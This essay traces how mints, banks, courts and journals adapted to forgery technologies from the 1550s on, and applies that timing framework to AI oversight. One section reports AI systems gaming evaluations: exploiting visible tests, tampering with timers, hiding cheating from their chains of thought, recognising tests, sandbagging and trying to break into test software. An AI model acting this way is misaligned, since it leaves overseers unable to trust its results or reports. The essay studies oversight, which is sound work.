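# How fast verification institutions adapt to new forgery technology, and what that predicts for AI oversight

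## What a verification lag is and how it is measured

A verification institution is a body whose job includes deciding whether an object, record or claim is genuine. Central banks do this for banknotes, courts for evidence, scientific journals for the images and data in the papers they print, and companies called certificate authorities for the identity of websites. A forgery technology is a method or tool that makes convincing fakes possible, makes them cheaper, or lets more people produce them. When a new one appears, an old check begins to let fakes through until a better check replaces it. The verification lag, or adaptation lag, is the time from when a forgery technology becomes usable to when a check that counters it is in general use.

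People who oversee AI systems now face a similar problem, because an AI's work and its behaviour in a safety test can look right when they aren't. The time banks and courts took to catch up with forgers is therefore some evidence of how long AI overseers may take, provided someone measures the earlier cases consistently.

### How a check fails while its rules stay the same

Even a simple check depends on a lot of work. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *A Brief History of Currency Counterfeiting* (2019) reports that central banks fund research into new security features and run centres that analyse counterfeits. Many also give the makers of note-processing machines access to counterfeits to test whether the machines detect them. This work results in a rule that a shop assistant can follow, such as "accept a note if it has the watermark".

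The rule relies on an unstated assumption that forgers can't make the watermark, or can't make it cheaply enough to profit. A new technique that makes this assumption false doesn't change the rule itself.

People also generally trust video and audio partly because faking them has taken so much time and money, according to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019). In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis argues that cheap deepfakes (realistic videos made with machine learning) make even genuine footage carry less information. He uses Brian Skyrms's account, in which a signal carries information about something to the extent that it changes its probability. If a fake would look just like the real video, seeing the video changes the probability that the event happened by less.

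The arithmetic is short. For any check,

odds of genuine after passing = odds before × (share of genuine objects that pass ÷ share of forged objects that pass).

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 documents, 100 of them forged, and its checks pass every genuine document and 2% of the forgeries. Two forgeries get through, or about one in 5,000 accepted documents. If a new tool lets 80% of forgeries pass, the same number of attempts gets 80 through, or about one in 125. But a cheap tool also attracts more forgers. If 1,000 of the 10,000 documents are now forged, 800 get through, and about one accepted document in twelve is false. The bank's clerks have applied its checks correctly throughout, which is one reason an institution can be slow to notice the change.

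### Five dates and the lags between them

Five dates describe any case:

1. The technique is usable. People other than its developers can make fakes with it that pass the current check.
2. The institution recognises the problem. A warning, a minute or a report shows that the institution itself, and not just one worried expert on its staff, knows that the check no longer works.
3. The institution commits to a remedy, for instance through a law, a budget or a contract for a particular new check.
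4. The remedy is in general use. Most of the objects or transactions that matter now go through the new check.
5. The institution stops accepting the old, easily forged objects.

The recognition lag runs from the first date to the second, the decision lag from the second to the third, and the rollout lag from the third to the fourth. The adaptation lag is the sum of all three. The legacy tail runs from the fourth date to the fifth. Until it ends, a forger who can't beat the new check can go on copying the old objects. If an issuer promises to honour its old notes for ever, the tail never ends.

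Monetary economics has long used a similar division. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), Milton Friedman split the delay in a government's response to an economic disturbance into the time from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. Textbooks now call the first two together the "inside lag". His division differs slightly from the one for forgery. He counted printing new tax forms and briefing taxpayers in his second lag, whereas the equivalent work on a new banknote belongs to the rollout lag. His third lag also ends with the policy's effects, but an adaptation lag ends once the new check is in general use, whether or not fraud has fallen.

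Friedman split the total lag into parts and compared policies on each part to support his claim that measures officials decide on case by case generally take longer than automatic ones, such as unemployment payments that rise by themselves in a slump. The split is useful for studying forgery because equal totals can have different causes. Two institutions might each take ten years to adapt, one because nobody noticed the forgeries for eight years and the other because it took eight years to replace several million machines. Better detection would help the first but do almost nothing for the second.

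### A worked example

A hypothetical board licenses electricians by issuing paper licences with an embossed seal, which customers check by touch. In 2000 engineers at a trade fair demonstrate a machine that can copy a seal from a photograph. The machine goes on sale in 2002. In 2005 a court convicts someone of selling fake licences, the first such crime on record. The board warns its members about the machine in 2006 and votes in 2008 to build an online register that customers can search by licence number. By 2011 most customers use it. The last sealed licences expire in 2016.

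Counting from 2002, when the machine went on sale, the recognition lag is four years, the decision lag two and the rollout lag three. The adaptation lag is nine years, and a legacy tail of five years follows. Other starting points give quite different answers:

| Start of the count | Year | Recognition lag | Adaptation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 2000 | 6 years | 11 years |
| Machine on sale | 2002 | 4 years | 9 years |
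| First recorded crime | 2005 | 1 year | 6 years |

The board did the same things in every row, but how fast it appears to have adapted depends on the starting event. The lag is eleven years if measured from the demonstration, and the board was unaware of the problem for more than half of that time. The board looks alert if the lag is measured from the court case, because it reacted to that within a year.

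The first recorded crime is usually the easiest starting date to find, but probably the worst to use. Crimes are recorded only after they are detected, so the less an institution looks for them, the later the first recorded crime will be and the faster its response will seem. Measuring from the first demonstration can make the response seem too slow, because some demonstrated techniques require a laboratory and never affect anyone outside it.

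Philosophers have a version of the same dispute. *Real Fakes*, a paper on online misinformation, compares an "existence view", on which the threat to knowledge depends on whether convincing deepfakes exist, with an "ability view", on which there is a threat as long as people could easily make them. Suppose a voter sees genuine footage of a politician using a slur. No deepfake of that kind exists, but the politician's opponents could easily have made one, and were about to when the real video appeared. The voter could very easily have fallen for a fake, and the existence view cannot account for that. But the ability view may lead to implausibly wide scepticism.

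Dating a case from when the technique is usable amounts to taking the ability view, and it has the same difficulty. With enough money and patience, somebody could always have forged almost anything, so "usable" needs a limit on skill and cost, and different historians will set that limit in different places. The fourth date also depends on a threshold. If half of the customers used the register by 2011 but nine in ten only by 2013, the choice of threshold changes the lag by two years. Most cases are therefore better reported as a range than as a single figure, and any pooled estimate across cases has to account for those ranges.

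### When an institution sees the threat coming

The recognition lag can be negative. Friedman noted that a government with accurate economic forecasts could recognise the need for action before the need arose, though he thought poorly of the forecasters and advised against relying on them. Forgery may give more warning than the business cycle, because techniques often appear in public before criminals can afford them.

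Suppose the licensing board had sent someone to the trade fair and issued its warning in 2001, a year before the machine went on sale. Its recognition lag would be minus one year. With the same two years to decide and three to roll out the register, the adaptation lag would be four years instead of nine. That figure may be a little low, because it is hard to get people to pay for a remedy before any fraud has happened. A board could lose part of the time it gains by early recognition to a longer decision lag.

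As forgers get faster, issuers have more reason to start work on the next security feature while the current one still holds. The Reserve Bank of Australia found that technology has made counterfeiting easier and shortened the time for which each new feature holds, and issuers have responded by bringing out new notes more often. Suppose an issuer has an adaptation lag of nine years and each of its features holds for six. If it starts work on the next feature only when forgers have beaten the last one, its check doesn't work for nine years out of every fifteen, or 60% of the time. If features hold for only three years, that rises to nine years out of every twelve, or 75%, even though the issuer's adaptation lag hasn't changed.

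### Feature checks and source checks

The licensing board's remedy also moved its customers from a feature check to a source check. A feature check, such as running a thumb over a seal, judges an object by its own properties. A source check, such as looking up a licence number, confirms the object with its issuer or origin through a separate channel.

Most familiar security measures on money and passports are designed for feature checks. *Identity Document and Banknote Security Forensics* (Centeno, Terrades and colleagues, 2019) sorts them by whether they are in the document's material, its inks or its printing. It also describes how criminals try to copy each new feature as soon as governments add it.

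A better copy of the seal doesn't help a forger get past a source check. The forger has to corrupt the issuer's records or intercept communication between the customer and the issuer, which are different crimes from copying a seal and need different skills. But a source check works only if the issuer keeps good records and answers queries, and if people bother to ask, which they don't do for something as small as a ten-pound note.

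*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the official US guidance on proving identity, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a related distinction. "Evidence validation" checks whether a document is genuine and accurate, while "attribute validation" checks whether the core facts about the person are accurate. A skilled forgery can carry a real person's true name and date of birth, so it can fail the first check and pass the second. A third step, identity verification, checks whether the applicant is the document's real owner. The board's register would not catch a thief with a stolen licence, who would pass both the thumb test and the lookup.

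### The comparison with AI

AI oversight is the tests, monitoring, audits and laws people use to check what AI systems do and whether they are reliable. Like a bank clerk, an overseer often has to judge by signs, in this case the AI's output, its report of how it worked and its behaviour in a test. Any of these can look right when it is wrong.

With output, the main worry is reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by exploiting how people or programs grade it instead of doing the task as intended. For example, an AI might find the tests for a program and write code that does nothing but pass them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing, cites cases from the evaluation group METR in which leading models exploited visible tests, reused cached answers or tampered with the timer that measured their speed. In these cases, the score was the feature being checked, and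 the models found an easier way to produce it than doing the task as intended.

An AI's report of its work often includes its chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out before its answer. People can check these steps for misconduct, but the steps may not mention it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. It counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat some of the time. The models' chains of thought often didn't mention the cheating, and when staff asked about it afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI adds that "cheating" need not imply an intent to deceive. The comparison with forgery doesn't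 require intent either, because a false result misleads the person who relies on it regardless of how it was produced.

Behaviour in a test is the most difficult of the three. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and it is useful only if the system would behave much the same outside the test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Some models may also score below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a case of a model recognising a test. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often that it seemed to be in a test that Apollo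 concluded the results could not be reliable evidence of alignment, meaning whether the model acts as people intend.

Reading an AI's answer or its written reasoning is a feature check. Asking the model whether it cheated is not a source check, because the reply comes from the system that did the work and not through a separate channel. A log of the model's actions kept by the evaluator's own software is closer to a source check, and so is repeating the work independently. But a log is safe only while the model can't access it, and AISI notes that models have already tried to break into the software that runs their tests.

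The five dates apply to AI oversight with little adjustment. The technique is usable when models can produce the misleading result, and the legacy tail ends when developers and regulators stop accepting scores from the tests that models can beat. It is harder to say whether the lags will be similar in length, because an AI model's successors, unlike a banknote, may get better at passing inspection over time.

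## Clipped coins and forged banknotes, 1550s to 1865

English silver coins in the sixteenth century were worth about as much as the silver in them. Anyone who clipped a coin, shaving a little metal from its edge, could spend it at full value and keep the shavings as profit. Clipped coins were hard to spot because mints made coins by hand. A worker cut a blank from a sheet of silver with shears, laid it between two engraved dies and struck the upper die with a hammer. The coins varied in shape and the design often sat off-centre, so a clipped coin looked much like an intact one that had been badly struck. Weighing a coin would reveal the missing silver, but few shopkeepers weighed every shilling.

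Machines made coins regular enough for a missing edge to show. Rollers pressed the metal to an even thickness, a cutter punched out round blanks, and a screw press stamped both faces squarely. Another device marked the edge with lettering or fine grooves. Clipping the coin removed these marks, so anyone could spot it without scales. Invention & Technology's *Illegal Tender*, a history of American counterfeiting, describes a simpler safeguard that Massachusetts used in the 1670s, a raised circle around the margin of the coin's face.

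Marked edges did not prevent other kinds of fraud. Some American criminals sawed gold coins in half, scraped out the middle, filled it with cheap metal and soldered the halves together. Bankers and merchants caught these coins with a device that had slots for measuring a coin's width and thickness and a balance for weighing it. Because gold is denser than the filling, a doctored coin of the right size was too light.

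### A century of delay at the mint

A mint in Paris was using rollers and presses in the early 1550s, and Eloy Mestrelle, a French moneyer, struck machine-made coins at the Tower of London from 1561. The Tower mint dismissed him about ten years later and kept making coins with hammers. Another Frenchman, Nicholas Briot, made small numbers of machine-struck coins in the 1630s. England didn't switch permanently to machines until the early 1660s, using an edge-marking process that belonged to a third Frenchman, Peter Blondeau.

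The main opponents of the presses were the mint's own workers, the moneyers. They earned a fee on the weight of coin they struck, so somebody else's press threatened their income. They also argued, fairly, that the early presses were expensive and much slower than a team of men with hammers. When the mint finally adopted the presses, the moneyers kept the contract to make the coin and ran the machines themselves, so they had less reason to object.

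The adaptation lag usually runs from the arrival of the forgery technique, but clipping is too old to date. Adoption took about a hundred years from Mestrelle's first coins, which showed that the remedy was available in London. Nearly all of that was decision lag, because the mint already knew that people clipped coins.

The old hammered coins stayed in use beside the new ones after the 1660s, which undid much of the benefit. By the later seventeenth century, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the money in circulation had fallen to half its legal weight, and one coin in ten was counterfeit. A new crown and a badly clipped one could each be spent for five shillings, but the new one might hold twice as much silver. People therefore spent the clipped coins and hoarded or melted the good ones, so striking more good coins would only have supplied more silver for melting.

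Parliament had to stop people paying with the old coins at face value, which it did in 1696, more than thirty years after the new coins were introduced. Over the next few years, in the Great Recoinage, the mints melted the hammered silver and struck it again. Taxpayers bore much of the loss, partly through a new tax on windows.

The marked edge did not stop counterfeiting, and Isaac Newton, who became warden of the mint in 1696, spent much of his time there pursuing counterfeiters. He tracked down the most important of them, William Chaloner, whose fakes had a face value of £30,000, and Chaloner was hanged. Clipping also continued where other coins circulated. In 1704 Newton set the standard weight of the Spanish piece of eight, the most common coin in the American colonies, at about 27 grams. Invention & Technology quotes a New York sea captain's complaint that not one in a hundred weighed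 that much.

### The first £1 notes

The Bank of England's paper money became a problem a century later, when new groups of people began to use it. In February 1797, a surprise French attack set off a run on the banks. By 27 February the Bank's bullion reserve had fallen below £1 million, according to Crosby's *The Bank Restriction Act (1797) and Banknote Forgery*. The government stopped the Bank from paying out gold for its notes, and Parliament renewed this "restriction" repeatedly until 1821.

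Gold coin grew scarce, so the Bank issued £1 and £2 notes for the first time. Until then its smallest note had been £5, worth more than £500 today, according to *Inimitable notes* (2023) by the Bank's curator Jennifer Adam. Merchants had handled such notes for years, but most labourers had never held one, and many couldn't read.

The forgers used an old technique. The Bank printed its notes in black ink on white paper from engraved copper plates, and thousands of people worked as copper engravers. The £1 note reached people who had no way to judge its workmanship.

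The quality of the notes fell as the Bank rushed to produce them. It issued more than 700,000 in the month after the crisis. According to Invention & Technology, a copper plate gave about 5,000 good impressions before it showed wear, so printing that many notes would have used up about 140 plates. The Bank's engravers recut worn plates and engraved new ones by hand, and each plate drifted further from the original. David Jury's *Printing the inimitable*, an essay on the history of security printing, reports that people at the time generally thought genuine notes varied more than forgeries did. Bank officials relied on "secret marks", which were really accidental scratches and faults in the engraving.

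Even the Bank's engraver, Garnet Terry, struggled to identify forgeries. Crosby writes that Terry testified at a French forger's trial that he could swear a £2 note was forged only because of one mark, which the Bank changed every month.

### Prosecution as the main defence

Forging a Bank of England note had carried the death penalty since 1697, and knowingly passing a forged one, called "uttering", had carried it since 1725. After 1797 the Bank relied mainly on these laws. It prosecuted more than 2,000 people during the restriction and the years just after it, according to *Prisoners' Letters to the Bank of England, 1781-1827* (London Record Society, 2007). It paid for the cases itself, and its solicitors directed a network of lawyers, constables and informers around the country.

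By 1801 the directors could see that the restriction would last and that the existing law would lead to an intolerable number of hangings. Their solicitors drafted a new offence, knowingly possessing a forged note, with a fixed penalty of fourteen years' transportation to Australia. The Bank then offered to drop the capital charge against most people it caught if they pleaded guilty to possession. Mary England, arrested in London in January 1814, accepted the offer and spent nine months in prison with her four children, waiting for a ship. When she wrote that she was destitute, the Bank sent her 10s. 6d. a week.

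People like her were easy to catch and replace, but the engravers were hard to catch and hard to replace. In *Managing the Gallows* (2007), the historian Randall McGowen describes a Bristol alderman who obtained a forger's name from a condemned man in 1804. The solicitors replied that knowing who made the notes was "not much help" unless they could arrest him.

A royal commission on banknote forgery came to a similar view in January 1819. The commissioners thought that the recent flood of forged small notes had come from "a very few plates only", made by skilled men with considerable capital, mostly in one part of the country. Their report, printed in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, rejected the popular belief that people without money or talent could easily forge notes and were doing so all over the country. It recommended a very large reward for the conviction of an actual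 forger. If the commissioners were right, twenty years of prosecutions had mostly removed people who distributed forged notes rather than those who made them.

### What the Bank's figures count

McGowen also compiled a yearly series of forgeries and prosecutions from the Bank's records, which Mockford reproduces in a thesis. The figures below compare the first year of the restriction with its last full year. The circulation figures are approximations derived from the rates.

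| | 1797 | 1820 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged notes returned to the Bank | 901 | 30,217 | 34 times |
| Prosecutions | 2 | 404 | 202 times |
| £1 and £2 notes in circulation | £0.87 million | £6.7 million | 8 times |
| Forged notes per £1 million of small notes | 1,040 | 4,500 | 4 times |

The number of forged notes rose 34-fold, but much of that increase occurred because there were more small notes to imitate. The number of forgeries per £1 million in circulation rose just over fourfold, and that rise came late. In 1806 the rate was about 940, slightly below its 1797 level, even though small notes circulated for only about ten months of 1797.

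The Bank may deserve some credit for that. McGowen says a few early improvements to its banknotes reduced forgery for a time. The most important was probably a watermark of wavy lines, which was too complex and costly for most forgers to copy. Adam places this change after the design competition that ended in 1821. *The Search for the Inimitable Note*, a detailed history on a collectors' site, dates the Bank's legal monopoly on the paper to 1801. The earlier date is more likely, because the 1801 law also made it a crime to possess the tools for making banknote paper.

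The protection didn't last. Jury gives about 3,000 detected forgeries for 1803 and 31,000 for 1817. Forgeries increased even though the Bank prosecuted far more often, going from one prosecution for every 450 forged notes returned in 1797 to one for every 75 in 1820.

In 1820 the Bank of England caught 4,500 forgeries for every million small notes in circulation. That rate is high by modern standards, but it is still less than half of one per cent. The Reserve Bank of Australia put Australia's rate at around 10 counterfeits per million notes in 2019.

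The true share was probably higher, because the Bank could count only the forgeries that came back to it. Anyone who presented a forged note lost its full value, and after 1801 anyone who knowingly held one could also face transportation. People who doubted a note therefore had good reason to spend it quickly and say nothing. Paying compensation would have brought more forgeries in, but it can also encourage forgers. Australia's Commonwealth Bank used to pay the public £4 for each forged £5 note, and stopped in 1921 for that reason.

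Forged notes also took time to reach the Bank. If every forgery eventually came back, after an average of two years in circulation, steady returns of 30,000 a year would mean that about 60,000 were circulating at any moment. If half never came back, the number would be larger. Nobody knows the average delay or the share that never came back for 1820, so the series is better evidence of the trend in forgery than of its level. Even the trend could be misleading if the public outcry after 1817 made people check their money more carefully.

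The Bank's inspectors also made mistakes both ways, accepting forged notes and rejecting genuine ones. An 1850 article in Charles Dickens's magazine *Household Words*, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, describes a London shopkeeper in 1818 who distrusted a customer's £10 note and sent it to the Bank to be changed. The Bank's clerk exchanged it for ten £1 notes, but half an hour after the customer had left, the clerk ran into the shop to ask for a replacement because the £10 note was forged.

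Inspectors could also mistake a genuine note for a forgery. A court at Haverfordwest in Wales had condemned thirteen people to death, chiefly on the word of a Bank inspector named Christmas. The next morning an acquaintance showed Christmas another note, which he examined at leisure and pronounced forged. His colleagues in London found that it was genuine, and the thirteen escaped hanging.

### How many people were hanged

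According to many accounts, more than 300 people were hanged for these offences. The Bank of England's own pages are inconsistent. Its *Counterfeit and imitation notes* reports that more than 300 people were hanged between 1797 and 1821, while Adam reports that more than 300 were sentenced to death between 1797 and 1817. *The Search for the Inimitable Note* gives 313 hanged by 1818, and the *Household Words* article gives 330 in twenty-one years.

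The 300 are almost certainly death sentences rather than executions. Crosby writes that 32 people were executed in 1817, but McGowen's series lists 32 capital convictions for that year, so a writer seems to have confused the two at some point. The difference matters because courts of the period sentenced many people to death for property crimes and then reprieved most of them. The London Record Society's editor adds that execution was much more likely in the Bank's cases than in other property crimes, at least around 1800, so we can't simply apply the usual share of reprieves to the 300.

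No official total of executions exists. The Bank kept thorough statistics on its trials but, as McGowen found, declined to keep any on executions, probably to avoid seeming to decide who died. According to Hansard, Sir James Mackintosh, the MP who led the campaign against the forgery laws, told the Commons in January 1819 that fifty people had been executed for forgery in the previous three years. The total for the whole restriction was therefore probably well above fifty but no more than about 300.

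### The search for a note nobody could copy

Throughout this period, critics asked why the Bank didn't print a better note. Alexander Tilloch, a London publisher, had proposed one in 1797, with fine crosshatching printed from a raised surface, which he said no copperplate engraver could reproduce. Leading engravers, including William Blake, supported him. The Bank gave the design to Terry, who made a copy, and the directors turned Tilloch down.

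This became the Bank's regular test. When an inventor submitted a design, the Bank had its own engravers try to copy it, reasoning that forgers could copy whatever its engravers could. A committee set up in 1802 considered about 37 ideas by 1809 and adopted none. By the summer of 1818 the Bank could show the royal commission a file of 108 projects, with specimens of the proposed notes and of its own imitations. The commissioners heard from about seventy more people. They judged nine of the schemes worth close study and gave one a trial.

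They did not think the Bank had been negligent. They argued that few people were forging the existing note, and that if an ordinary engraver could make a good copy of a new one quickly and cheaply, at least as many would soon be forging that. A new note with striking features could even make forgery easier, because the public would learn to look for the special mark and stop looking at the rest of the note, so a forger would only have to imitate the mark. The Bank also needed at least fifty plates in use at once, all as nearly identical as possible, which ruled out many clever designs.

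General Thornton, an MP, thought the test was unfair. According to Hansard, he told the Commons in April 1818 that many artists thought Terry's version of Tilloch's design was too bad to deceive anyone. He also suspected that the Bank was spending as much on prosecutions as Tilloch's plan would have cost. Hansard records that in February 1821 another MP, Mr Curwen, conceded that nobody could make a note that was impossible to imitate, and asked only for one that would be ruinously expensive to forge.

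Curwen had identified a real weakness in the Bank's method, which tested whether a design could be copied but ignored how much work the copying took. Terry's copy of another design, by Thomas Chapman, reached the directors almost a year after the proposal, and the need for a year of a skilled engraver's time would have deterred some forgers. The Bank replied that a rough imitation might fool the public anyway. The commissioners had seen people taken in by "very miserable imitations", and they feared that the same carelessness would reduce the benefit of any better note.

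Mackintosh was astonished that they treated carelessness as an obstacle. He said it was a condition of the problem, and that a security feature was useless unless people could spot it at a hasty glance. This seems right, and it also explains why the search failed. The Bank kept measuring how well an expert could copy a note, but it needed to know how bad a copy a tired shopkeeper would accept.

Augustus Applegath and Edward Cowper, two printers who began work with the Bank around 1818 with an advance of £1,200, took their project furthest. Their note eventually used up to five colours, and its back was an exact mirror image of its front. A curved plate first printed the design on a leather pad. The paper then passed between the plate and the pad, taking the front from the plate and the back from the pad, so the two sides always lined up. The machine could print 1,200 notes an hour, and the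 Bank installed a steam engine to drive it.

*The Search for the Inimitable Note* reports that in September 1821 the Bank's new engraver, Bawtree, produced a copy of the five-colour note that satisfied the directors, who then ended the project and compensated the partners. The *Household Words* article, also reproduced on Dickens Journals Online, describes a Bank printer who matched the two sides of such a note using only two plates and a hinge. It dates this a few years earlier, so it may describe a different trial.

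Sir William Congreve, one of the royal commissioners, had submitted his own designs, which the Bank also rejected. His method of printing two colours from interlocking plates later protected tax stamps and medicine labels for about a century, although Jury notes that other printers imitated its look by ordinary means.

### Taking the small notes away

By the time Bawtree finished his copy, the problem had mostly gone. The Bank resumed full gold payments on 1 May 1821, withdrew the £1 and £2 notes and replaced them with gold sovereigns. *Household Words* reports fewer than a hundred convictions and eight executions for offences involving the Bank's notes over the next nine years. In 1820 alone there had been 404 prosecutions. The Bank briefly issued small notes again later in the decade, and McGowen finds that it also revived the possession charge, in four cases in 1826 and one in 1829.

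Mackintosh had expected this. He pressed for an inquiry in 1818, arguing that it would either find a better note or prove that only a return to gold would work, and he openly thought the second more likely. But Crosby attributes the return to gold to inflation and the national debt after the Napoleonic Wars, not to forgery, so the Bank might have gone on prosecuting people for years if the public finances had allowed it.

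The recognition lag in this case was tiny, since forged notes were coming back to the Bank's cashiers within weeks of the first small notes. The watermark arrived after about four years and seems to have helped for a while. The remedy that worked was withdrawing the £1 notes, which took twenty-four years. About twenty-two of those were decision lag, because Parliament committed to the withdrawal only in 1819. Even this figure makes the Bank's record look better than it was, because no better check on a £1 note ever came into general use.

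### American banknotes

The United States had the engraving that the Bank's critics wanted. Around 1804 Jacob Perkins, a Massachusetts inventor, worked out how to engrave soft steel and then harden it. A steel plate lasted about 30,000 impressions, against 5,000 for copper. Perkins could also press a steel roller onto the finished plate and use the roller to make identical plates. Massachusetts required its banks to use steel engraving from 1809. In 1851 H. C. Foote, who wrote a guide to detecting counterfeits, declared that a perfect imitation had become physically impossible.

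Invention & Technology agrees with Foote about this, yet counterfeit notes were widespread. The federal government issued no paper money between the Revolution and the Civil War, so the country depended on notes from private banks. There were 208 state-chartered banks in 1813 and more than 1,600 by the Civil War, and they issued at least 7,000 different notes. Hardly anyone knew what most of them should look like, so a forger could pass an imperfect copy of a fine engraving to a shopkeeper who had never seen the original.

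Forgers often didn't need to copy anything. They bought the worthless notes of failed banks, scraped off the name and printed a sound bank's name instead. They could also buy a failed bank's plates at auction, or print notes for a bank they had invented. A shopkeeper had to ask whether the note was real and whether the bank existed and was solvent.

Publishers responded with counterfeit detectors, printed guides that described good notes and listed known bad ones. The earliest appeared in Boston in 1805, and they were common by the 1820s. One from 1839 listed 1,395 bad notes, including some from twenty banks that had never existed. Detectors did not cover forgeries that nobody had noticed yet, and someone at the counter had to look the note up.

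In 1862 the *New York Times* claimed that 80% of the banknotes in circulation were fakes. More cautious estimates ran from a third to a half. These were guesses, and can't be compared directly with the Bank of England's count of returned notes. But even a third is so far above the Bank's half of one per cent that forgery was very probably much more common in America, although American notes were much better printed.

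Engraving a false plate took months, but by the 1850s a photographer could make a nearly perfect facsimile of a banknote in a few hours. Early fakes were two photographs pasted back to back. *Banker's Magazine* warned of the danger in 1856. Photographs were black and white, so banks began printing large letters and figures in red, blue or green. When the federal government issued its own notes during the Civil War, it printed the backs in a green ink that people thought was harder to remove than other inks, and the notes became known as greenbacks.

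The answer to photography therefore took only a few years, but it didn't work for long. Forgers learned to separate the colours with filters, masks and bleach. Photographic methods remained their best tool for about a century, until the arrival of colour copiers, which led to the dollar's later redesigns.

Fixing the larger problem required reducing the number of issuers. From 1863 banks could take a federal charter and issue notes to a common design, which the Treasury printed under strict controls. A heavy federal tax then drove the state banks' own notes out of use, nearly sixty years after the first counterfeit detector appeared. Australia used a 10% tax to drive out its banks' own notes in 1910.

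At first the uniform currency made forgery easier in two ways. People trusted the government-backed notes and examined them less closely than the old ones, much as the commissioners in London had feared they would with a distinctive new note. Forgers could also now copy a single design that would pass anywhere in the country.

In July 1865 the Treasury founded the Secret Service to hunt counterfeiters. Its agents infiltrated gangs and traced sales of printing supplies, which got them closer to the people making the notes than the Bank of England had usually come. By the end of the century they had largely suppressed the trade. A gang could depend heavily on a single engraver. When Ben Boyd, who supplied an Illinois ring, went to prison in 1875, scores of people lost their livelihood, and the ring's members plotted to steal Abraham Lincoln's body and ransom it for Boyd's release.

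## Altered photographs in courts and scientific journals, 1860s to 2026

Photography helped forgers copy banknotes, but it also gave courts a new kind of evidence, and people faked photographs almost from the start. In 1869 a New York magistrate heard fraud charges against William Mumler, who sold portraits that appeared to show a dead relative behind the sitter. Other photographers described several ways to fake such images. The magistrate suspected a trick but released Mumler because the prosecution hadn't proved its case.

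In the 1870s the portrait photographer Eugène Appert sold pictures of supposed atrocities by the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government of 1871. He photographed the real locations, posed actors in them, pasted on the heads of actual Communards and painted in smoke and blood. Much of the French public seems to have believed the pictures, according to the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote's essay *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (Cardiff University, 2023).

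Courts and scientific journals both came to depend on photographs. American judges required a witness to vouch for each picture, while journals mostly accepted pictures without checking them until the 2000s.

### A witness for every picture

American judges treated a photograph much like a map or a sketch. A witness who knew the scene had to testify that the picture was a fair and accurate likeness. The jury could then treat it as an illustration of the testimony, but in theory it proved nothing by itself. Lawyers call this approach "pictorial testimony".

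Judges adopted it largely for reasons other than forgery. The law professor Cheng (2026) gives several in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, drawing on Jennifer Mnookin's 1998 history of photographic evidence. Judges feared that photographs would be too convincing and would take over the jury's job. They also disliked evidence that proved itself, because it would make witnesses matter less. And they already had a procedure for diagrams that they could apply to photographs. In 1904 John Henry Wigmore, the leading writer on American evidence law, declared that a photograph was "simply nothing" without a person's credibility behind it.

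For most of the twentieth century this theory, which Cheng calls an "intellectual embarrassment", was a poor description of how photographs work. A genuine photograph is usually better evidence than a person's memory, and jurors often believed the witness because of the picture, not the other way round.

Requiring a witness to testify that a picture matches what they saw eventually became unworkable in some cases involving security cameras. If a camera films a burglary in an empty shop, there is no such witness. Courts therefore developed the "silent witness" theory, under which they admit a recording if the process that produced it was reliable enough. A shop manager might explain how the camera worked and who had held the tape since the burglary. American states took up the theory at different times, and South Dakota's supreme court was still setting out its requirements in 2021.

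### Trust that follows the cost of forgery

Cheng explains this history with a model in which people judge evidence by starting from a base rate, a rough idea of how often things of that kind are genuine. The base rate depends partly on how hard forgeries are to make. Most people accept a banknote without much thought because counterfeits are rare. They are warier of a witness in a lawsuit because lying is easy, so they look for motives to lie and for other evidence that supports the testimony.

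The share of documents and recordings that are genuine changes with technology. When printing equipment was expensive, a printed letterhead was harder to fake than a handwritten note. Cheap colour printers reversed that, and the handwritten note may now be more trustworthy. Most recordings have been genuine because good fakes were hard to make. If anyone can make one in seconds, a smaller share will be genuine, and people will judge a recording mainly by who presents it.

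On this view, deepfakes don't call for new rules of evidence. Courts would go back to relying on witnesses, or technology might preserve some trust in images, for instance through cryptographic marks that phones add when taking pictures. Cheng accepts that jurors who know little about deepfakes will make mistakes at first. But jurors also put too much faith in eyewitnesses, and courts generally deal with that through cross-examination, expert testimony and occasional jury instructions.

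The eyewitness comparison is weaker than it looks. Cheng notes that New Jersey's supreme court decided in 2011 that ordinary cross-examination wasn't enough to test eyewitness identifications, and ordered jury instructions and pretrial hearings on their reliability. Some reformers now want something like those hearings for deepfakes.

If one in five videos offered in court is forged and jurors can't tell which, jurors who have adjusted their trust to that rate will somewhat doubt every video, including the real ones. This is the loss of information that Fallis described. Their average level of trust is about right, but they still need other evidence to identify the fakes.

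### When newspapers faked their photographs

Habgood-Coote also doubts that deepfakes will destroy trust in recordings, but he bases his argument on the history of newspapers. He is answering the philosopher Regina Rini, who argues that recordings discourage people from lying because a video could prove them wrong. She fears that realistic deepfakes would remove this deterrent and leave viewers to rely on the word of whoever made the video.

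Until the 1880s, American newspapers couldn't print photographs, so engravers copied them by hand and often embellished them. Half-tone printing, which reproduces a photograph as a pattern of dots, removed the need for engravers, but newspapers kept embellishing photographs. The engraver Stephen Horgan wrote in 1884 that newspapers altered all photographs to some degree before printing them. The editor of a photography magazine said "everybody fakes" in 1898.

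Habgood-Coote cites the historian Andie Tucher, who found that photographers began to argue among themselves about which alterations were acceptable. Over time they developed shared rules and a professional identity, photojournalism, with a stigma against faking. If Rini were right, readers would instead have stopped trusting newspaper photographs in general. Habgood-Coote concludes that people who rely on a camera also rely on a community of people who use cameras properly, and that norms against making realistic deepfakes may do more good than detection software.

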